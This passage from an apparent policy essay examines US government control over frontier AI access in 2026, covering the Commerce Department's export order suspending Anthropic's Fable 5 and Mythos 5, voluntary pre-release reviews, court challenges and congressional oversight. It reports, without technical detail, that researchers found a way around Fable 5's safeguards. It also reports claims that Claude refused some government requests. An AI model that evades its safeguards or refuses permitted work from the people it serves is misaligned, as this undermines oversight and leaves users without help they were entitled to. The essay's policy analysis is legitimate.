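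Altman called the review a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "a very good partnership". Brockman declined to describe the process when reporters pressed him, saying he did not want to misstate its nuances. Customers therefore knew that the government had reviewed Astra, but not what it had tested or whether it had found anything wrong.

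### Whether a developer can refuse

A government request leaves a developer free to choose only if the developer can withstand the consequences of refusing. The US government can make those consequences severe in at least three ways: it can issue an order, stop buying from the company, or investigate it.

When officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the company knew that a government order had left Anthropic's Fable 5 unavailable to everyone for the past two weeks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, argued that the supposedly voluntary programme was really an involuntary system of preapproval. The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with the foundation's side of politics, reached the same conclusion and called the action against Anthropic an implicit threat to every later model.

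The government is also a large customer. Since February, the Defense Department has been fighting in court to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", after a dispute over a contract for AI on classified systems. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on the day OpenAI released Astra. A refusal to buy is not necessarily a punishment, since the government may choose its suppliers, but a developer that wants defence contracts has a reason to avoid a dispute over a launch date.

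Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. He is also a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the administration's AI task force met the companies in December to set the White House accord's deadlines. A company might hesitate to refuse a request from a task force whose vice chair is investigating it, though nothing public suggests that Ferguson used the investigation to influence a release.

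American courts have had to distinguish requests from threats in free speech cases. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, sued Maria Vullo, New York's former chief insurance and banking regulator. The group alleged that Vullo had urged insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. At one meeting, she allegedly told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its violations of insurance law if it cut ties with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment.

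The Court explained that officials may try to persuade people but may not coerce them in order to punish or suppress speech. The test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of adverse government action. Courts consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official referred to adverse consequences. No single factor decides the case, and the threat need not be explicit.

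The strongest sign of coercion in the GPT-5.6 case is the government's power over OpenAI. After what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to believe that the government could act against it too. The other factors are less clear. The exact words of the request are not public, and neither OpenAI nor the White House has described a threat. OpenAI wrote that cooperation was the strongest path to a broad release, which suggests that it expected refusal to cause a longer delay. It may have feared an order or thought that a short test would reassure officials.

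Even a coercive request might not violate the rule in *Vullo*, because that rule protects speech. Officials who wanted to delay GPT-5.6 because it could help hackers would argue that they were restricting a dangerous tool regardless of the views in its output. OpenAI could reply that a language model produces text and that people use it to express themselves. OpenAI would have a much stronger case if officials had asked it to change the model's political answers in exchange for permission to launch. The Center for American Progress fears such a demand but offers no evidence of one.

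The case still helps judge whether a request is voluntary, whatever a court would decide about speech. By that standard, the GPT-5.6 request looks at least partly coercive, because the government had recently shown what it could do. The Astra review looks more like cooperation, because OpenAI had slowed the model down itself. But the government's powers were the same in both cases. Google also gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July. None of these episodes shows what would happen to a company that refused.

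Large developers may also have reasons to welcome requests. By working with the government, they get advice from people who see classified intelligence and can help write the rules. Ropes & Gray predicts that as more companies take part, the voluntary framework could become an expected standard, and companies that stay out could face informal pressure. A company that helped write the draft may find that standard easy to meet, while a smaller competitor that has never seen the text would still have to meet it.

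In *Vullo*, the gun group sued, and the insurers that had allegedly given in to the regulator did not. A developer that complies with a request has similarly little reason to go to court, particularly if it expects to launch within weeks. Customers who have to wait have more reason to object, but to prove coercion they would need to know what officials said to the developer, and neither the officials nor the developer would have much reason to tell them.

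## Government control by order

In government control by order, officials use a legal power to compel a developer to limit access. The US government first restricted access to a frontier model this way on 12 June, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By the administration's account, Anthropic had just refused a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5, which suggests that refusing such a request can lead to an order.

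### From launch to shutdown

According to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and officials did not object. Another person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test the model and approved its release, as reported in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

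National security officials already had doubts about Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report on the organisations with access to Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

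On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking capabilities of every frontier model, not only Anthropic's. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

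According to an Anthropic source, officials phoned the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. They cited a national security threat but gave no details. Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor and kept the models running. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived more than four hours after the call. Some later accounts, including the Atlantic Council's, say this written order set the 90-minute deadline, but the order took effect immediately.

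Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign staff and people such as doctors working in American hospitals on visas. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it had switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

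### How access returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Later negotiations went better. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other officials, while Amodei kept his distance to reduce friction, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Fortune (2026).

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also restored access for foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under the controls, even though it has cybersecurity filters and Mythos 5 does not. Releasing Mythos 5 first makes sense if the main concern is who is using a model, since officials could check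 each organisation on the list but not everyone with a Claude account.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

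Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of commitments. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised designated government partners early access to the models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to provide computing power for joint research. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the bypass and said it stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

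After the controls ended, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to foreign partners, but it kept coordinating with the government over when the remaining members of Project Glasswing, American and foreign, could regain access to the model. The government thus continued to control access by request, and Lutnick could still issue another order.

### Whether the order was necessary

Officials and Anthropic disagree about nearly every step that led to the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes much of the dispute, and Axios' sources add details of the phone calls.

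| Disputed point | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Officials spent hours on Friday asking Anthropic to act | Anthropic first heard of a national security threat along with the 90-minute deadline |
| Anthropic's response | Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model | The company explained that the bypass was narrow |
| Danger | The bypass gave users a working cyber weapon | The bypass revealed a few minor flaws that other models could also find |
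| Reason for the order | Anthropic put its product before safety | The government misunderstood the evidence |

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that a senior White House official described the export controls to Politico as "a last resort" and said that officials had first begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Both accounts of the warning could be true if officials discussed the bypass in the morning without calling it a threat to national security. Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new filter in 90 minutes, so it had to choose between withdrawing Fable 5 and refusing. But it could have paused the model for a few days while it argued its case. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have prevented the order.

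The National Security Agency had earlier pressed for export controls, so it is doubtful that the bypass was the only reason for the order. Semafor reported that the government also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, though it was unclear what evidence the government had. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks.

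The government published no test results to support its claims. Lutnick mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, but Bloomberg found no explanation in the letter of why the restrictions were necessary. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when asked who had made that evaluation, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

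According to Anthropic, however, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The researchers may still have thought the original safeguards were not good enough for a model this capable, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing their evaluation.

Anthropic published more, although it had an interest in the result. It gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. If these findings are right, taking Fable 5 away deprived attackers of very little, since anyone could download Kimi's weights whatever the US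 government did.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research, because the model had given the kind of help defenders need.

Moussouris also signed the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (Stamos and colleagues, 2026), which security specialists sent to Lutnick and the national cyber director on 14 June. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led the effort. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories that evening, and SC Media later reported more than 100. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They added that any model that writes secure code must be able to recognise insecure code. They asked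 the government to lift the controls and to give developers time to fix problems before it enforced any future rules.

A hundred signatures are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the signatories described Amazon's research only as they understood it, and most had probably not read the report. Their claim that security teams already used other models for such work every day was better supported, but it also weakens their complaint that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Fable 5's filters already sent most security work to Opus 4.8, which stayed available. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, but the order did not cover Mythos Preview, which was only modestly weaker.

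Officials had a better argument than the published details of the bypass suggest. The model behind Fable 5's filters was much better at attacks than Opus 4.8, so a small gap in the filters could be a sign of a larger one. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of the level Mythos had reached. Showing that weaker models could match what Amazon got out of Fable 5 does not answer this worry, because a more determined attacker might get more out of it than Amazon did.

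Anthropic replied that the bypass had reached only its "safety margin", requests that are probably harmless but that the filters block as a precaution. Its testers had still found no universal jailbreak. On the published evidence, the bypass did not justify shutting down two models. Officials may have known of something worse, but they have not shown evidence of it.

### Speed and force

An order can work quickly. Little more than a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the shutdown of two models with users around the world. Anthropic did not comply with the demand it received by phone at 1 p.m., but it complied with the written order within five hours.

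Export lawyers are used to acting before they have all the facts. The case for the order, as presented in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), is that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that officials who suspect a dangerous transfer should stop it before judging the merits. They can reverse a mistaken suspension, but they cannot take back an exploit that a foreign intelligence service has already obtained.

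The order's defenders can also point to its results. Anthropic blocked the bypass it had called minor and promised the government more access and information. According to Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, Kessler told Congress that the controls were a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models across the government. He also said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary process. Knowing this probably made companies more likely to comply with later requests, but it also made their compliance less voluntary.

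### Nationality and misuse

The order restricted access by nationality, although the danger was misuse. An American criminal could lawfully have kept using Fable 5 and tried the bypass, while a British hospital could not have used the model. Rozenshtein warned that the controls might shut out some of the Anthropic researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic's foreign employees had to wait two weeks for permission to use Mythos 5 again.

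Nationality is more relevant to the risk Lutnick named, that foreign military intelligence would use the models. But Anthropic already prohibited access from China, and a foreign spy could use an American's account. The Atlantic Council points out that export controls normally target a particular use, such as developing a weapon, whereas this order cut off all foreign nationals regardless of use.

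The order stopped misuse by Americans only because Anthropic could not check customers' nationality. If the company had known every customer's citizenship, it could have obeyed the order and left the bypass open to everyone in the United States who was allowed to use the model. Officials had asked for a complete shutdown that afternoon and may have expected the order to cause one, although it did not require one.

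### The cost to lawful users

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had recalled a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it went offline, according to Nolan.

Customers had little protection under their contracts either. The law firm Spencer Fane explains in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that suppliers typically give credits for short outages, and that customers may be able to end the contract after very long ones. A suspension of two and a half weeks fell between the two. Some disruption continued after Fable 5 returned, because the new classifier more often misclassified ordinary coding and debugging as misuse and passed the work to Opus 4.8.

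### Terms settled in private

The government and Anthropic negotiated the end of the suspension without involving Anthropic's customers or competitors. Lutnick's final letter described Anthropic's commitments only in general terms. Spencer Fane notes that the letter contained no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. A hospital that had built its work around Fable 5 therefore had no way to judge how likely it was to lose access again.

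Other developers also learned little about how to avoid such an order. They could read about Anthropic's new classifier but could not learn how strong their own filters had to be. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that developers might become less open with the government about their models. Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, complained at the July hearing that the administration increasingly made policy through private letters to single companies instead of through rules that applied to all companies.

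Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Without such a process, it is hard to rule out that the order was partly a punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the motive was hostility to the company or extreme caution about security. If the department had published a standard beforehand, it could have shown that it would have treated OpenAI the same way.

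## What government control rests on and who can check it

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it could cite the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, whereas developers have no statute to cite for their early-access lists. Congress passed the act to regulate goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. At the time, companies were not selling access to anything like Fable 5, so the department's authority depends on how broadly "export" is interpreted.

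### From a statute to a private letter

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls exports through published regulations, where anyone can look up whether they need a licence to send a listed item abroad. But BIS can also tell a single company, in a private "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular activity. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), BIS has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, naming buyers it suspects of involvement with weapons of mass destruction.

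Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic was the same kind of letter, but it covered every foreign national in the world instead of a few suspicious buyers. Just Security calls that breadth unprecedented.

Accounts differ on which power Lutnick used. News Times reported that the letter cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* names section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, which concerns "emerging and foundational technologies". The letter may have relied on both.

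The difference matters because section 4817 applies to technologies that several agencies have identified together, through a process that includes public comment. Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee in July that the June order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global reported. Kessler may be right if the letter rested on the military intelligence rules, but if it rested only on section 4817, it is hard to see how the department could skip that process.

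The letter applied to foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed exports" rule, which treats revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's country. The rules do not count green-card holders as foreign. If an engineer in Texas explains a controlled chip design to an Iranian colleague on a work visa, that counts as an export to Iran. This makes sense for know-how, because the colleague can take that knowledge home.

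For a hosted model, the same rule could apply inside a customer's business. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a deemed export could occur when a foreign employee uses an internal tool that passes requests to a controlled model. A hospital with foreign doctors might have to find every tool that does this.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

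A customer of a hosted model receives its answers but not the model itself. In an opinion on cloud computing, a similar service, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that a company renting out computing power does not export anything, because it sends the user no software or technology. The company therefore had no duty to ask about its customers' nationality.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) addressed a closer comparison, in which customers used a provider's software on the provider's servers without downloading it. BIS found no export of software there either, even if the customer was a foreign government using normally restricted encryption software. DeButts (2014), a lawyer, thought this completed the explanation of how companies could offer cloud software abroad without an export licence. By this reasoning, Anthropic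 exports no software when a doctor in London types a question into Fable 5.

BIS wrote in 2014 that such a service might still involve an export of technology. If a model gave a foreign user controlled technical data, such as the design of a missile part, the answer itself could be an export. BIS had warned in 2009 that providers need a licence if they know their service will directly help someone build certain weapons, even if they export nothing.

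Neither exception fits the June order well. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled information in their answers. BIS had also said that controlled information is not released merely because someone could access it. The essay suggests that the department could, in principle, have added the models to its list of controlled items.

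The department briefly had an entry of that kind. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI diffusion rule, which among other things controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". Even that rule covered the weights, which customers of a hosted model never receive. Without it, Anthropic could not have learned from any published rule that Fable 5 needed a licence.

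The department can still defend its position. Each opinion answered one company's question, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. A model that can find and exploit software flaws for a foreign user also gives that user much of the benefit of owning a copy. This is a sensible argument for a new rule, but a weaker one for applying the old rules in a new way without warning. The department has not abandoned its theory, since Lutnick's letter letting some organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June still referred to deemed exports, Axios reported.

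### What a court can review

People harmed by a federal agency can usually sue it under the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge can then make the agency produce the record behind its decision, and can overturn the decision if it was "arbitrary and capricious". Agencies must also usually invite public comment before issuing a rule.

Title 50 of the US Code exempts the department's work under the Export Control Reform Act from nearly all of these requirements, including the provisions on judicial review. The department must still offer a hearing before it imposes a civil penalty. Anthropic therefore had no right to a hearing unless it disobeyed Lutnick's letter and the department sought to fine it.

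A company can still argue in court that an order violates the Constitution, or that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it. The second argument is hard to win, because courts generally require a plain violation of the statute. A judge who thought the department's reading of "export" was wrong but debatable might let the order stand.

Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. Legion, an American legal software company with staff in Canada, told the court that losing the models had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and that the company had a contractual right to use Fable 5, MLex's *Anthropic customer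 Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. Courts usually dismiss a case when they have nothing left to undo, although Legion could argue that Lutnick had kept the power to reimpose the controls. The order had lasted 18 days, less time than most courts need to decide such a case. Officials could therefore restrict a model for a few weeks at a time and rarely have to defend the legal basis in court.

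Future orders may also harm fewer Americans who could sue. A law firm's overview published by Mondaq (2026) notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy after the order so it could collect data on users' citizenship, which could let it keep serving Americans under a future order.

### The free-speech argument

The constitutional argument with the longest history comes from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The government told him he needed an export licence, and he sued. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 in his favour in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. It reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion,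 with no firm deadline for a decision and too little review by courts. The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges reached a new decision.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court also accepted that the government may regulate what code does if there is an important reason, such as national security. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it.

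These cases are imperfect precedents for AI models. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code that other people could read, whereas nobody can read Claude's weights as an argument, and Anthropic does not want to publish them. Their code is more comparable to the text a model produces, which people do read. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a civil-liberties group, told The National that people who develop and use AI keep their First Amendment rights, including the right to share and receive information. He also objected that the public did not know what factors officials used to decide who could have the new models. The *Bernstein* panel's complaint about unlimited discretion applies well to Lutnick's letters, which gave no criteria for restoring access or taking it away again.

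The government's best reply, which it could also make about GPT-5.6, is that it was restricting a dangerous tool, not opinions. A working exploit can shut down a hospital even if its author also meant to make a point about programming. Courts also tend to defer to officials on national security, particularly when the evidence is secret.

This reply works for exploits but not for most of what people lost in June. Fable 5's users also lost help with essays, contracts and medical questions, and its filters were already sending most security requests to an older model. A judge applying the test from *Junger* could ask why the government had not restricted only security work. An American user or developer would probably have to bring such a case. Users abroad would have little chance, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

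### The dispute over military use

In a separate dispute, Anthropic sued the government over the military's use of Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used a version called Claude Gov since March 2025. Claude Gov's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. That autumn, the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude.

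Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI made possible. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and said he would otherwise designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, on the ground that Claude was essential to national security.

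Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The department then sent formal notices under two procurement laws. Anthropic had to challenge each law in a different court, and the courts reached opposite results:

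| | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August | 25 September |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Risk the law covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may disrupt or manipulate a system |
| Designation | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Free-speech claim | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms |

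Lin found very little evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its own product. The government's whole case was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated after the announcements by Trump and Hegseth. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but the government did not dispute that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is on the department's systems. He also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for concern, which supported the company's claim of retaliation. Two days after writing the memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and said "we are very close here".

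The D.C. Circuit judges wrote that they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, because they were applying a broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. Under the broader law, the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) describes evidence that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents.

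Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she did not think Congress had meant supply chain risks to include a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. Her reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the term. A buyer who dislikes a product's published limits can choose another product without a blacklist. The majority's reading is more plausible for contractors that build Claude into military systems, since commanders may not know that a system depends on Claude until Claude refuses an instruction.

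Both rulings remain in effect. The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but the D.C. ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (The Vanguard USA) quotes the company's argument that the panel had extended a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to potentially every government contractor. On 18 November, the government opposed the request, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

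The case concerns military purchasing rather than who else may use a model, but it suggests how a challenge to an export order might go. The Export Control Reform Act blocks ordinary review, but a developer could still claim retaliation because retaliation for speech violates the Constitution. Lin's finding that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic would help such a claim, while the D.C. ruling would help the government argue that it was responding to the company's conduct. But Lin made that finding after the government had to submit its reasons, and a developer fighting an export order might have much more trouble getting the government's reasons.

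Even a successful lawsuit can take months. Anthropic sued on 9 March and won in California more than five months later. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war.

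### The government as a customer

While the Defense Department was calling Anthropic a threat to national security, other parts of the government wanted its newest model. Lin's ruling cited April news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Mythos and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

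The government also has a conflict of interest when it decides who else gets a model. The NSA designates covered frontier models and pressed for export controls on Anthropic. It also spies on foreign computer systems, and unknown software flaws help it do that. If hospitals and software companies get the same model, they may find and fix flaws that the agency would like to exploit. The Defense Department has a similar interest, since the terms under which it used Claude allowed offensive cyber operations.

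There is no public evidence that either agency delayed anyone's access for this reason. Many officials would also rather see American hospitals protected, and the NSA has a defensive mission too. But outsiders cannot tell whether officials use their head start under the voluntary framework only for testing.

A government agency that buys and depends on one developer's model also has a reason to avoid restricting that developer too harshly, and to treat it leniently when it breaks a commitment. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in the meeting at which he threatened Anthropic. An official who wants a better contract could also threaten a restriction to get one, and the developer might agree to terms unrelated to the model's danger.

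Separating the officials who buy models from those who restrict them would reduce this problem. Anthropic raised the same problem when it selected its own investors for Project Glasswing, but it could not stop its competitors from releasing their models.

### Congress, inspectors and voters

Congress can change the law, withhold funding and investigate. It can also read classified documents, so officials have less excuse for refusing to explain an order to its committees than to the public. The Export Control Reform Act requires the president to notify two committees before amending the export regulations. But a letter to one company does not amend the regulations, so Lutnick could probably send one without notifying them.

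On 18 June, some members of Congress asked the Commerce Department what criteria it would use to restore access, how long that would take, who would make the decision and whether other developers had received similar letters (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). These are the right questions, but individual members cannot compel an answer. That takes a subpoena, which the majority party controls.

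Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). When the majority changes in January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, suggested that this would generate a great deal of paperwork.

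So far, lawmakers have promised to investigate AI companies, the administration's ties to industry, government surveillance and chip exports, among other subjects. House Democrats have already opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings linked to Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip sales. An investigation of ties to industry could easily include how officials chose trusted partners, but Lau and colleagues report no specific promise to examine those choices or the June order. Democrats have not settled who would lead the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against it to protect their own committees' authority.

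Investigations could reveal the reasons for the June order, and public embarrassment might make officials more careful about the next one. But a president can veto a bill that narrows the Commerce Department's powers, and Democrats do not have the two-thirds majority in either chamber that an override requires.

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside federal agencies who can demand internal documents and report what they find to Congress. They would be well placed to compare the organisations an agency accepted onto a secret list with those it rejected, but they could not order the agency to change the list. Their independence has limits. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

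Voters can replace the officials who control access, but Anthropic's customers cannot replace its founders. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice. But a vote combines opinions on dozens of issues, so officials can learn almost nothing from it about whether a particular hospital should have had Mythos 5. After the election, the Commerce Department also remained under the same president, whose term runs until January 2029.

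## Whether holding a model back gives defenders time

The main argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders a head start over attackers. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, a controller that provides this benefit has a stronger claim to legitimacy than one that delays access without any benefit. The benefit depends on defenders fixing flaws before comparable models spread, but so far they have found far more than they have fixed.

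### What early access found and fixed

Anthropic promised in April to report on Project Glasswing within 90 days, and published an update after 45. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

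Mozilla's result is good evidence that the restricted model made a difference, although Mozilla's staff may also have searched harder the second time. Anthropic reported how many flaws the partners as a whole had found, but not how many they had fixed.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes a running count of the results. A mailing-list post archived by Openwall (2026), a security project, preserves the figures for 22 May. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported more than three times as many flaws:

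| Open-source flaws found by Claude models | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
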